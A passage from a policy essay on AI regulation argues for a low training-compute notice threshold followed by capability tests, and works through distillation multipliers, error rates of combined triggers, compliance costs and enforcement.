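| Notice at 10^24 FLOP, then tests | Notice yes, further duties if it does well on the tests | Notice yes, further duties if it does well on the tests | Notice before training, duties after |

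The student's benchmark result is uncertain because nobody can tell from a teacher's size how much it will help the student. If distillation cut the compute needed by the full factor of ten that Pistillo and Villalobos allow for, the student would perform like a model trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and easily pass the threshold. A factor of about 3.7 would be just enough to reach it.

The relative threshold would have to fall to 1/250 of the leaders' compute to cover the curated run, and to about 1/370 to cover the student. A threshold that low would no longer single out the leaders, which was its main attraction.

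### A low line, then tests

Among the triggers that work before training, only a sample of the training data would register better data well, and developers would be reluctant to provide one. The other triggers that register it mostly work after training. Several proposals therefore use compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. LawAI calls compute an excellent initial filter and recommends capability tests as its complement. Heim and Koessler, and Koessler and colleagues at GovAI, take the same view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also says that compute shouldn't be used alone, and that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

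A law that uses both a compute threshold and a capability test can cover models that exceed both or models that exceed either, and the choice greatly affects its error rates. Suppose that the compute threshold misses 5 per cent of the models that warrant oversight, the capability test misses 20 per cent, and the errors are independent. The law then misses 24 per cent of these models if it requires both, but only 1 per cent if it accepts either. Accepting either also covers more harmless models. If the compute threshold wrongly includes 40 per cent of them and the capability test 10 per cent, the law covers 4 per cent of harmless models when it requires both and 46 per cent when it accepts either.

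In May 2024, SB 1047 included a benchmark clause as an alternative to its compute threshold, which extended the bill to more models. A cost test later replaced that clause. Models above the compute threshold also had to meet this test, so it could only reduce the number covered.

A low first line offers a compromise. If it misses almost nothing, the law's misses come mainly from the tests, and the tests also remove most of the harmless models. To allow for a compute multiplier of m, the first line has to be

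T_notice = T / m

where T is the threshold the law would use for ordinary data. With T at 10^25 FLOP and m at 5, near the top of the range for better web text, the notice line is 2 × 10^24. Allowing a factor of ten for distillation lowers it to 10^24, which covers both examples with room to spare.

At that level, much of the argument about what to count matters less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and the teacher models used in distillation, and warns that narrower rules let developers leave out large parts of their work. The student's own training is enough to cross a 10^24 threshold, so its developer could name the teacher in the notice instead of estimating the teacher's compute.

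The notice could be short, listing the planned compute, the main data sources, any teacher models and a contact person. After training, the developer would submit scores on a standard set of benchmarks, and would have no further duties if the scores were low. A model with high scores would be tested for dangerous abilities, and the safeguards it needed would depend on the results. LawAI suggests that one set of paperwork could cover models that differ only slightly, while rules against misuse may have to extend to distilled versions.

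LawAI does not estimate the cost of such a system. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so $100,000 of compulsory testing would raise the developer's costs by about a seventh. This is a good reason to limit the first stage to a notice and benchmarks the developer would run anyway. The government would need four or five people to read 1,000 notices a year, at one working day each. The detailed tests need scarcer expertise and could quickly occupy a unit as small as the EU's.

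Critics such as Sacks could object that a low threshold invites officials to later impose heavier duties on everyone who files a notice. LawAI's suggestions address some of that worry. The law can state its purpose and limit future changes to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. It can also exempt small businesses from some duties and stop covering a model that has been in use for months without contributing to the risk.

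Some developers won't file notices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many did nothing as a result. A regulator could compare the notices with newly released models and public benchmark scores, much as Epoch AI did when it searched for models above the EU threshold. This would quickly find a strong open-weight model, but not one that a company kept for internal use.

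The threshold would also have to keep falling. If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, the threshold would need to be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to cover the same abilities. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission normally starts treating a model as general-purpose, so developers in the EU would at least be familiar with the number.

Even a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP is far too high to cover many specialised biological models. A threshold low enough to cover one such as RoseTTAFold would require notices for a huge number of harmless models in every other field. For biology, a rule based on data makes more sense, such as the controls on sensitive virus data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.
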